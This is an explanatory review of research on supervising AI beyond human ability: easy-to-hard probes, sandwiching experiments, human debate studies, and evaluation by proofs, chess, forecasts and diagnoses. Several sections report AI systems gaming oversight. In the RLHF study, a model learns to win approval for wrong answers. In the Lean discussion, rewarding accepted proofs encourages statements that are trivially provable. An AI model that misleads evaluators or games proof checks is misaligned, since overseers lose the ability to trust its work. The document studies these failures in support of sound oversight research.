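Canavan and colleagues tested whether easy-to-hard training still works when something other than truth distinguishes the hard questions. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a linear probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge other statements. They compared this method with methods that use no labels, and with combinations of the two. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, without written reasoning.

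In one test, Canavan and colleagues gave the model two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. They then added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. They suspect that the professor's opinion had more effect because it stands out more to the model.

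The result was similar on LIAR, a collection of public political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the task was to judge whether a statement was factually correct, most methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only some methods that combined many probes avoided this.

Canavan and colleagues also list "human beliefs" among the features that could stand out more than truth. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and knowing what people believe helps with that even when the belief is false. Labels on easy questions can't train a model to give the true answer over the one people believe, because what people believe about those questions is nearly always true. The professor test comes closest to this case, but its prompt stated the professor's answer, whereas a model would normally have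 to infer what people believe.

Canavan and colleagues detected the loss of accuracy because they had gold labels. The professor was right half the time, so a model that always followed the professor would be 50% accurate. If the professor had also written the answer key, that model would have scored 100%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, warns that such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe, for example if developers relied on the method to detect AI lawbreaking that people would miss.

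Unbalanced data was less of a problem for easy-to-hard training. In one dataset, models had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Methods trained on these sequences did poorly when 99% or more of the examples were safe. The easy-to-hard probe wasn't trained on them, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. With the 70B model, the probe gave a randomly chosen safe sequence a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one 87% of the time. With the 8B model, this fell to 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

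The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by how much of the variation in all the scores came from variation within the mathematics scores:

Relative confidence = ½ × variance of mathematics scores / variance of all scores

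This measure is 50% when the two kinds of statement get the same distribution of scores, and approaches 100% when the opinions all get scores near the average for mathematics. No method that used no gold labels for these statements reached 60%, even though some ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. One label-free method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is artificial, and some methods mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart. On questions beyond human ability, testers may not know which ones have an answer, so they couldn't easily spot a method that is overconfident about those that don't.

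### Hard questions that someone has answered

All these experiments use questions that are hard for some people or for small models, but whose answer key somebody could still write. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't check whether their models had seen the test answers in pretraining, something that can't happen with questions nobody has answered. To avoid this, they suggest using test questions that are private or were collected after the models' pretraining data.

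*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example in which developers can't train directly on the skill they want. They might instead train a model to predict the results of existing tests of AI honesty, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model may learn only to predict their flawed results, even though the two skills seem closely related. Developers can't measure how well the skill transfers unless they can judge the new tests. The paper suggests studying the problem on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or on research completed after a model's training data ends.

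Known answers also limit what a good result on hard questions can show. A high score on the college questions in MMLU is evidence that a model isn't imitating a high-school student, but the model could still be imitating the experts who wrote the answers.

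## Non-expert supervisors tested against expert labels

A design called sandwiching uses people to represent a supervisor who knows too little, instead of the small model or easy questions used so far. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 for tasks on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts supervise the model without help from experts, who judge the result only at the end.

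*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates the design with medical advice. A language model has read more medical research than any doctor, along with plenty of outdated and mistaken writing. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical book. If doctors then approved the advice, the method might also work where nobody is qualified to check.

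### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method they could think of, letting people chat with the model. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a 52-billion-parameter assistant and another 100 without it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that kept them from reading the whole story.

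| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The study used existing answer keys instead of recruiting experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Nobody could give them that feedback if the model had surpassed the experts. Each result comes from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had scored higher alone than the model did, and so was no longer a weak supervisor. Participants could still be confidently wrong. When their combined vote on an MMLU question was at the maximum confidence on the scale, it was right 81% of the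 time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose participants knew some answers and guessed among four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known about 43%. If they took the model's answer on the other 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 75.6% in total, almost exactly their actual score. They could have done this without being able to tell when the model was wrong, and the gain would disappear once the model correctly answered every question they knew.

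### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiments on questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. In the first, 192 people discussed two-choice questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In the second experiment, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

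A supervisor who always accepts the model's answer would score 75% on the first set of questions, so a method improves on the model alone only if it scores above 75%. This is a harder test than comparing people's scores with and without the model.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. The experiments used 507 human judgments. Judges chose between two statements and picked the true one 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single copy of the model argued for one assigned answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When groups of judges combined their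 answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is still close to guessing. GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate, so people would have done far better by asking it, provided it answered honestly. Debate is meant for situations where a supervisor can't count on honest answers. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related claims, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

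These studies differ in who or what serves as the expert. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles that the AI debaters could cite, so they lacked information more than training.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to help non-experts specify a website in professional detail. In the main experiment, one language model played the non-expert and another scored the specifications against target documents that a language model had written. Breaking the task into small choices raised the share of requirements met from 36% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these scores measure how well models satisfied other models, so the study's smaller tests with real users and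 human judges are better evidence of whether non-experts can supervise a model.

### How experts check a key

GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 448 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question and revised it after a second specialist in the same field had tried it and suggested changes. A third specialist then tried the revised version. Three people with expertise in other fields also attempted it with full access to the web, spending over half an hour on average. The specialists who tried the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognized in retrospect. The non-experts chose it 34% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

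A sandwiching experiment needs that gap. But the specialists disagreed with the answer key on 26% of questions, and each time at least one of them was wrong or the question was faulty. If every question has one right answer, the error rates of the key and the specialists must average at least 13%. The disagreement rate doesn't show how the errors are split. The key could be perfect and the specialists wrong 26% of the time, or both could be wrong equally often.

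Testers often use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions that the specialists generally got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Agreement among three experts removes nearly all independent errors. Suppose the writer and both specialists are each wrong on 14% of questions, which would produce roughly the observed disagreement, and that they choose among the three wrong options at random. They would then be wrong on only about 1 in 2,000 of the questions on which all three agree. Nearly every wrong answer left in the subset would therefore be a mistake shared by experts in the field.

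A model that scored 90% on GPQA would match the answer key more often than the specialists did, which is decent evidence that it is better than a specialist facing an unfamiliar question. It doesn't show that the model is better than the question's writer, who had time to prepare and whose mistakes count as correct.

Experts agree much less when the task calls for judgment. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two specialists judged which research question in each of 50 pairs was less obvious. They agreed on 60% of the pairs. Given how often each specialist chose each verdict, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Agreement this close to chance makes it doubtful that each pair has a correct answer.

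### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the same people's verdicts on a model's answers with gold labels, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This common method trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. In this study, an automatic reward stood in for people's approval during training.

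For each task, human evaluators then judged 250 outputs from the model before training and 250 from the model after it. They had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer to a two-option QuALITY question was right, and ten minutes for a programming problem, where they could run the code. The gold labels for QuALITY came from three to five people with no time limit, and the gold labels for programming came from automatic tests, an average of 34 per problem. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, so they were limited mainly by time.

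| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. A developer with only the evaluators' verdicts would have concluded that training had improved the model. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

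Training the model changed how often the same people made mistakes in judging it, so their error rate on the original model could not be used to correct the trained model's score. The same was true of the automatic judges in Fiedler's study. When Wen and colleagues used the gold labels as the reward instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people supervising an AI agent on programming tasks. Some of the agent's outputs contained defects that produced no visible failure, and participants often missed them while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defects, and some had evidence of a defect but misread it.

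### Crowd workers and professional translators

In machine translation, the conclusion about whether machines had caught up with people depended on who judged the output. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese–English system had reached parity with professional translators, because bilingual crowd workers rated the two about equally. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested them on older, worse systems. Those studies had also compared the crowd workers with developers of translation software, who are seldom professional translators.

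In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed the same translations to professionals. When the professionals judged accuracy one sentence at a time, they had no significant preference either, and chose the human version in 86 of 189 judgments that were not ties. When they read whole articles, they chose it in 104 of 178. The machine had translated each sentence separately, and in one article it gave the same app three different names. Expertise was therefore not enough to reveal the difference unless the experts saw more than single sentences. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), however, professionals agreed with one another more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine.

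*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison using translations from WMT, an annual competition. Crowd workers and professionals rated the same translations on the same seven-point scale, and a separate group of professionals marked every error. The table gives the resulting ranks for five of the ten Chinese–English translations.

| Translation | Competition's crowd workers | Crowd workers, seven-point scale | Professionals, seven-point scale | Professionals marking errors |
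|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The competition's crowd workers ranked a professional's translation last of the nine they rated, but professional raters ranked it second of ten. Those crowd workers compared translations with a reference instead of the Chinese original, so the first column reflects more than a difference in expertise. The two middle columns are a fairer comparison, but the crowd workers' average scores there were all within 0.3 points of one another, so a little noise could reorder the ten translations. These workers also gave only one rating per passage, while the professionals gave three.

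For English–German, the competition's raters were researchers and translators instead of crowd workers, but they still ranked one human translation last of ten. The professionals ranked that translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, third. Freitag and colleagues think less skilled raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

These studies treat the professionals' judgments as correct. Läubli and colleagues state their assumption that human translation was still better, and take a judge's ability to see this as a sign of a good test. The assumption was reasonable at the time because professionals could point to the systems' mistakes. But a machine that translated better than professionals in ways they did not appreciate would have been rated worse under the same rules. Professionals also disagree with one another. Agreement between pairs of them was about 0.58 for English–German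 and 0.41 for Chinese–English, where 1 is complete agreement, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023).

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

On some questions, no single expert knows the answer, but several experts can each rule out some of the possible answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate a model's accuracy.

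Yin and colleagues' method needs multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, the tester picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary gold label, while a "no" gives what they call a complementary label, which identifies one wrong option.

A model that answers correctly always avoids the excluded option. A model that answers wrongly picks it one time in K − 1, because the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the excluded one. If v is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, its true accuracy is:

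a = (K − 1)v − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists exclude one option on each of 300 four-choice questions, and the model picks the excluded option on 30 of them. Then v is 0.9, and a is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The model is wrong on 90 questions, and it picks the excluded option on a third of those.

A complementary label carries less information than a gold label, so in this example a tester would need nearly four times as many for the same precision. The estimate becomes very noisy when there are many options and the model is often wrong. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, the estimated accuracy was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. On four standard benchmarks, with enough complementary labels to match the precision of gold labels, the estimates came within about 2 to 4 points of the accuracy measured on the full answer key.

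Yin and colleagues generated all of these labels from known answers, so their experiments test the formula but not how accurately specialists exclude wrong answers. Real specialists will sometimes exclude the right answer, and the formula magnifies these errors. If 5% of the exclusions on four-choice questions are wrong, a model that is always right picks the excluded option 5% of the time and gets an estimated accuracy of 85%. A model that has learned the specialists' misconceptions avoids those options and isn't penalized. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy and biased complementary labels, but a tester would still need to find out how often the specialists are wrong.

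If the specialists are reliable, the method could show that a model outperforms each of them, and perhaps any person working alone. It can't measure performance beyond what the specialists know collectively, because someone must be able to recognize the right answer in each field.

### When the experts are wrong too

Expert labels also contain errors, so the equations for supervisor labels apply to them too. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Non-experts get 300 wrong and experts get 50 wrong, including 40 that both groups get wrong.

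| | True accuracy | Score on the experts' key |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 70% | 73% |
| Model that gives the experts' answers | 95% | 100% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 95% |

The expert key correctly shows that both models are far better than the non-experts. But like any flawed key, it ranks the imitator above the model that is always right. Comparing the experts' answers with the non-experts' would not reveal the 40 errors the two groups share.

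No study seems to have directly measured how often experts and non-experts make the same mistakes. They probably share some, because experts started with the same schoolbooks and popular accounts as everyone else and may never have re-examined what they learned outside their specialty. Language models are trained on those sources too. A sandwiching experiment that uses questions on which experts know better provides little evidence about whether a model would answer correctly when everyone holds the same false belief.

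Experts can also miss errors because they are checking someone else's work rather than producing their own. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They then changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, little more than the 17% they changed where it was right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI research will contain errors unlike the ones people make, which reviewers may not know how to look for. It also argues that training on human feedback selects for errors that look correct.

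Experts can still recognize some work that is better than their own when judging it is easier than producing it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed peer reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. On average, they rated the points GPT-5.2 raised above those of the top-rated human reviewer, and they judged its reviews at least as good on 48.6% of papers. This is evidence that the model outperformed a typical expert on a task where another expert can follow the reasoning. The scientists also judged the AI reviewers' points to be correct less often than people's. If an AI reviewer had been right about something the whole field misunderstands, the scientists would have counted that point as an error.

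Sandwiching also requires experts to outperform the model, and in some fields they may no longer do so. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answered about 17% of questions correctly with language models and 5% without them. On several benchmarks, novices with models were nearly as accurate as experts or more accurate.

One response is to choose the test by how well people can check the answers rather than by how hard the task seems. Ansh, writing on the Alignment Forum, argues that fields where people can judge results are not always easier than fields where they can't. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making advanced AI safe, but cryptographers have had far longer to learn how to recognize a good design. Testers could therefore withhold the known answers in such a field and run a sandwiching experiment on the same model they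 plan to use elsewhere. They would still have to assume that a method that works in cryptography also works in the field where nobody can check the answers.

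## Tests scored by proofs, experiments and recorded outcomes

Expert labels aren't useful on questions the experts get wrong. Some questions avoid this limit because their answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. A weak chess player can see who won a game between champions, and a simple program can check a proof that took years to find. The same test therefore works for a beginner and for a model that is better than any human.

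| Question | What settles it | How the answer key can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does this theorem hold? | A program checks every step of a proof | The program checked a different statement from the one people meant |
| Who plays better? | The results of games | Luck, if there are few games |
| How likely is this event? | What happens, over many questions | An unlikely outcome rewards the worse forecast |
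| Does this substance have this effect? | An experiment | A measurement error |
| Who wrote this text? | A record made at the time | The record is false |

Answer keys based on proofs, experiments and recorded outcomes contain errors too, but mostly not the errors that people make when they try to answer the question. A model that has learned people's mistakes therefore usually gets no credit for repeating them.

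### Guessing an author's gender

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) compared a model with human labellers on a task with recorded answers. The task was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender. The researchers chose this task to study a skill that language models have and most people lack, not to make models better at guessing gender.

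Five annotators, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, labelled 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs. Wen and colleagues describe the human labels as perfectly consistent, which probably means that they never contradicted one another when a pair appeared in reverse order. They were still right on only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs, where guessing would give 50%. (53.8% fits 129 right answers out of 240 individual labels but no whole number out of 48, so these are probably averages over the annotators. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of five such people would be right about 68% of the time.)

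The model learned from labels it had produced itself, by a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score U:

U = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a label after seeing the other examples with their labels. The sum is high when the labels all seem to follow one rule that the model can apply. It would also be high if every example had the same label. The second term helps prevent this by counting contradictions, such as marking both "A is by the man" and "B is by the man" as true for the same pair. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

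Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. To avoid contradictions, one claim in each pair must be marked as true. The model can best predict the labels when they mark honesty and correct code as more harmless, because this fits its concept of harmlessness.

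Nobody can try every possible set of labels, so the search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and may also keep it if U falls, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. The search can also relabel earlier examples. On three other tasks, it needed two to four steps per example.

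The first column of figures below gives accuracy against the bloggers' own statements. The second gives the calculated accuracy of each model against one annotator's labels, assuming a supervisor error rate of 40% and independent errors. The last row is a hypothetical model that gives the annotator's answer 90% of the time.

| | True accuracy | Agreement score on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | 100% |
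| Model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 77.0% | 55.4% |
| Model trained with ICM | 79.7% | 55.9% |
| Model trained on gold labels | 80.5% | 56.1% |
| Imitator | 58% | 90% |

A tester with only the human labels would have concluded that ICM was barely better than guessing and the imitator was excellent. A model no more accurate than the annotators would have scored 52%, only 4 points below ICM. With 100 labelled test pairs, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points, so the tester could not have told the two apart. The assumption of independent errors may well be wrong, since the same stereotypes could mislead both the model and the annotators. Without it, ICM's agreement score could be anywhere from 39.7% to 80.3%, still far below the annotators' 100%.

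The model clearly outperforms the annotators here, but its skill comes from pretraining rather than from them. Pretraining text often appears beside its author's name or biography, so a model that predicts such text can learn how men and women actually write, whatever people believe about it. Some of these blogs might also have been in the Llama models' pretraining data, which Wen and colleagues could not inspect.

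The model did much worse with the human labels as examples in its prompt than with ICM. This was the only condition in which the annotators supervised the model, and their labels were barely better than chance. The result therefore shows little about a supervisor who is usually right but makes predictable mistakes.

### Poems about the sun

ICM finds labels that fit together, but false labels can fit together too. For example, the answers most people would give follow a pattern that a language model can predict well. The author-gender result is evidence that ICM found the truth in one case where people's guesses were poor. ICM also reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for gold labels. This is further evidence, but people wrote TruthfulQA's answer key, and plenty of text explains why those misconceptions are wrong, so the corrections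 may have been in the model's training data.

Wen and colleagues built a task to show where ICM fails. They pretended to like only poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which just one contained the word "sun". The model had to judge which poem was better. After ICM, its answers matched the hidden preference no more often than random guesses would, because the preference was unrelated to how the model already judged poems.

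The poem task is deliberately unfair, but a developer could run into the same problem by accident. ICM recovers only concepts that already stand out to the model, and its score U can't be used to detect that it has recovered the wrong one. In the poem task, comparing ICM's labels with the hidden preference exposed the failure. If ICM had learned to predict the annotators' guesses in the blogger task, comparing its labels with the bloggers' statements would have exposed that too.

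### Chess models that play better than their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can overcome the errors in its own training labels. They trained small language models to predict the next move in written records of Lichess games, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The human players were in effect the supervisors, and their moves, including their blunders, were the labels.

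Each model then played 300 games against three strengths of the chess program Stockfish, and the results determined its rating. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of every player they had learned from. The third did not exceed 1500.

The first two did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. At a temperature close to 0, it nearly always picks the move it predicts is most likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its expected result is the players' average. At a low temperature, the model behaves as if the players had voted on each move.

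The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in each of two positions. In the first, the other 60% split equally among four bad moves. In the second, the other 60% all choose the same bad move.

| | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Players who find the best move | 40% | 40% |
| Model finds the best move, temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
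| Model finds the best move, temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Low-temperature model agrees with a random player | 40% | 60% |
| Two random players agree with each other | 25% | 52% |

Sampling at low temperature removes the players' scattered errors but makes the model repeat their shared error every time. If the tester scored the model by how often it chose the players' moves, it would score higher in the position where it always blunders than in the other. In both positions, the model agrees with the players more often than they agree with one another, so agreement alone can't show which position contains the shared error. A game against Stockfish can, because the blunder loses material.

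In the real games, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000, its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it rose by more than 5 percentage points. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder, and a vote can remove the blunder if other players would have avoided it.

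They think the third model failed because its training games were less varied. In positions common enough to measure, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups did. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 who makes random slips, but the same is not true of a 1500 compared with a 2000. If so, the mistakes that separate a 1500 from a 2000 are ones that most players rated 1500 share, and averaging would not remove them.

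This is better evidence of outperforming a supervisor than the weak-to-strong chess results, which used correct puzzle solutions as gold labels and model-made errors in training. Here humans made the errors, there were many of them, and the score did not depend on the players' opinions. But the model improved only to the level of an ordinary club player. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

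### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematics supplies the clearest evidence for ability beyond that of human experts. Mathematicians have long had to trust one another's work because nobody can personally check every result, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, offers a way around this problem. A user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Lean's creator notes that other programs can check an exported proof independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026).

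In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers arguing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, with a proof in Lean. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. One exception is enough to refute it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that, according to a public build of the code, Lean accepted the proof that one exists. No mathematician had settled the question, so the model can't have copied the answer from a supervisor.

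Lean labels proofs without relying on human judgment, but the model surely trained on a great deal of human mathematics, including its mistakes. Developers can also reward a model when a program accepts its proof or when its answer matches a known solution. Wen and colleagues describe the latter as a standard way to train beyond human supervision. Both rewards penalize the model for making the same mistakes as mathematicians.

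The kernel can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement written in the code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though no valid proof of it can exist.

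That mistake is harmless because it would leave the author with no proof. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code accidentally requires n to be both greater than 3 and less than 2, no number qualifies, so any conclusion follows. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs would strongly encourage it to produce such statements.

Xena discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three, none with Lean code, over a sign error. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. The Lean proof likewise doesn't cover the December papers' claim that there are infinitely many exotic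 four-dimensional spheres.

Someone therefore has to read the statement, which can be hard work. The company Axiom's Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly written by AI. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked them all, and the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. This is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list, but weaker evidence against a definition that admits too much, since that could make the theorem easier to prove. The test still depends on human judgment, though to a lesser extent, because a person who misreads a definition can accept a theorem that means something else.

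### Forecasts

A forecast needs no reader to interpret a proof, but a single outcome says little about its quality. If an event has a true probability t and a forecaster gives it probability p, the expected squared error is:

t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

The first term comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster, while the second is the forecaster's own error. For an event with an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% has an expected error of 0.16 and a forecast of 60% has 0.20. One time in five, the event doesn't happen and the worse forecast scores better. Over many questions the luck averages out, and a forecaster who shares a popular misconception loses points for it, as does everyone else who holds it.

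*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professional team led the bot team by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so a true lead of 6 points for either side would also fit the data. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

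In these results, bots match very good forecasters but don't beat them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar finding from another benchmark, on which the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled people in July 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, probably because many of the bots were weaker.

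Forecasting bots are scored against real events, but their skill again comes mostly from general training. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a forecasting bot is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program that guides its research. The model's pretraining text includes people's confident and mistaken predictions and reports of what happened afterwards. The bots' ability to match professionals shows that they don't simply repeat common opinion, but it doesn't show how they would forecast if developers had trained them only on one group's predictions.

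Testers also have to wait for outcomes. A forecasting contest that ends in a few months can't include questions about the next thirty years, and by the time those questions have answers, nobody will be using the model that made the forecasts. A developer who needs to know today whether a model's long-range advice is sound has to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over. Testing on past events avoids the wait, but the model may have read about what happened.

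### Diagnoses

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for which hospitals had already recorded the answers, into simulations. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, who start from a short summary and can then ask questions or order tests. A second model with access to the whole case file replies, and makes up plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ran. A third compares the system's diagnosis with the published one. When doctors regraded 112 diagnoses from the system and from human participants, they disagreed with this grader on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

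The version published in *Science* in October 2026, which Microsoft announced as Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), compared the system with individual doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors | 36% with reference works, 22% without | 47% |

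A few wrong diagnoses in the key could not explain the lead. If both sides were scored against the same key, its error rate would have to be at least 23.5% to reverse the lead on the complex cases, by the rule that a true lead must exceed twice the error rate. But the key records the diagnosis that the patient's own doctors eventually reached with every test result available. If those doctors were mistaken, a system that found the true illness would be marked wrong. The system therefore outperformed single generalists working from partial information, not the hospital team, and no specialist teams took part.

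MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose models, which account for most of its ability. It did not learn medicine from the doctors it was compared with. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 was right 78.6% of the time with a simple prompt and between 79.9% and 85.5% as part of MAI-DxO. The models' training data included medical writing of every quality and may have included some of the cases. Nori and colleagues therefore kept the 56 most recent cases aside as a final test, many of which appeared after the training data ended.

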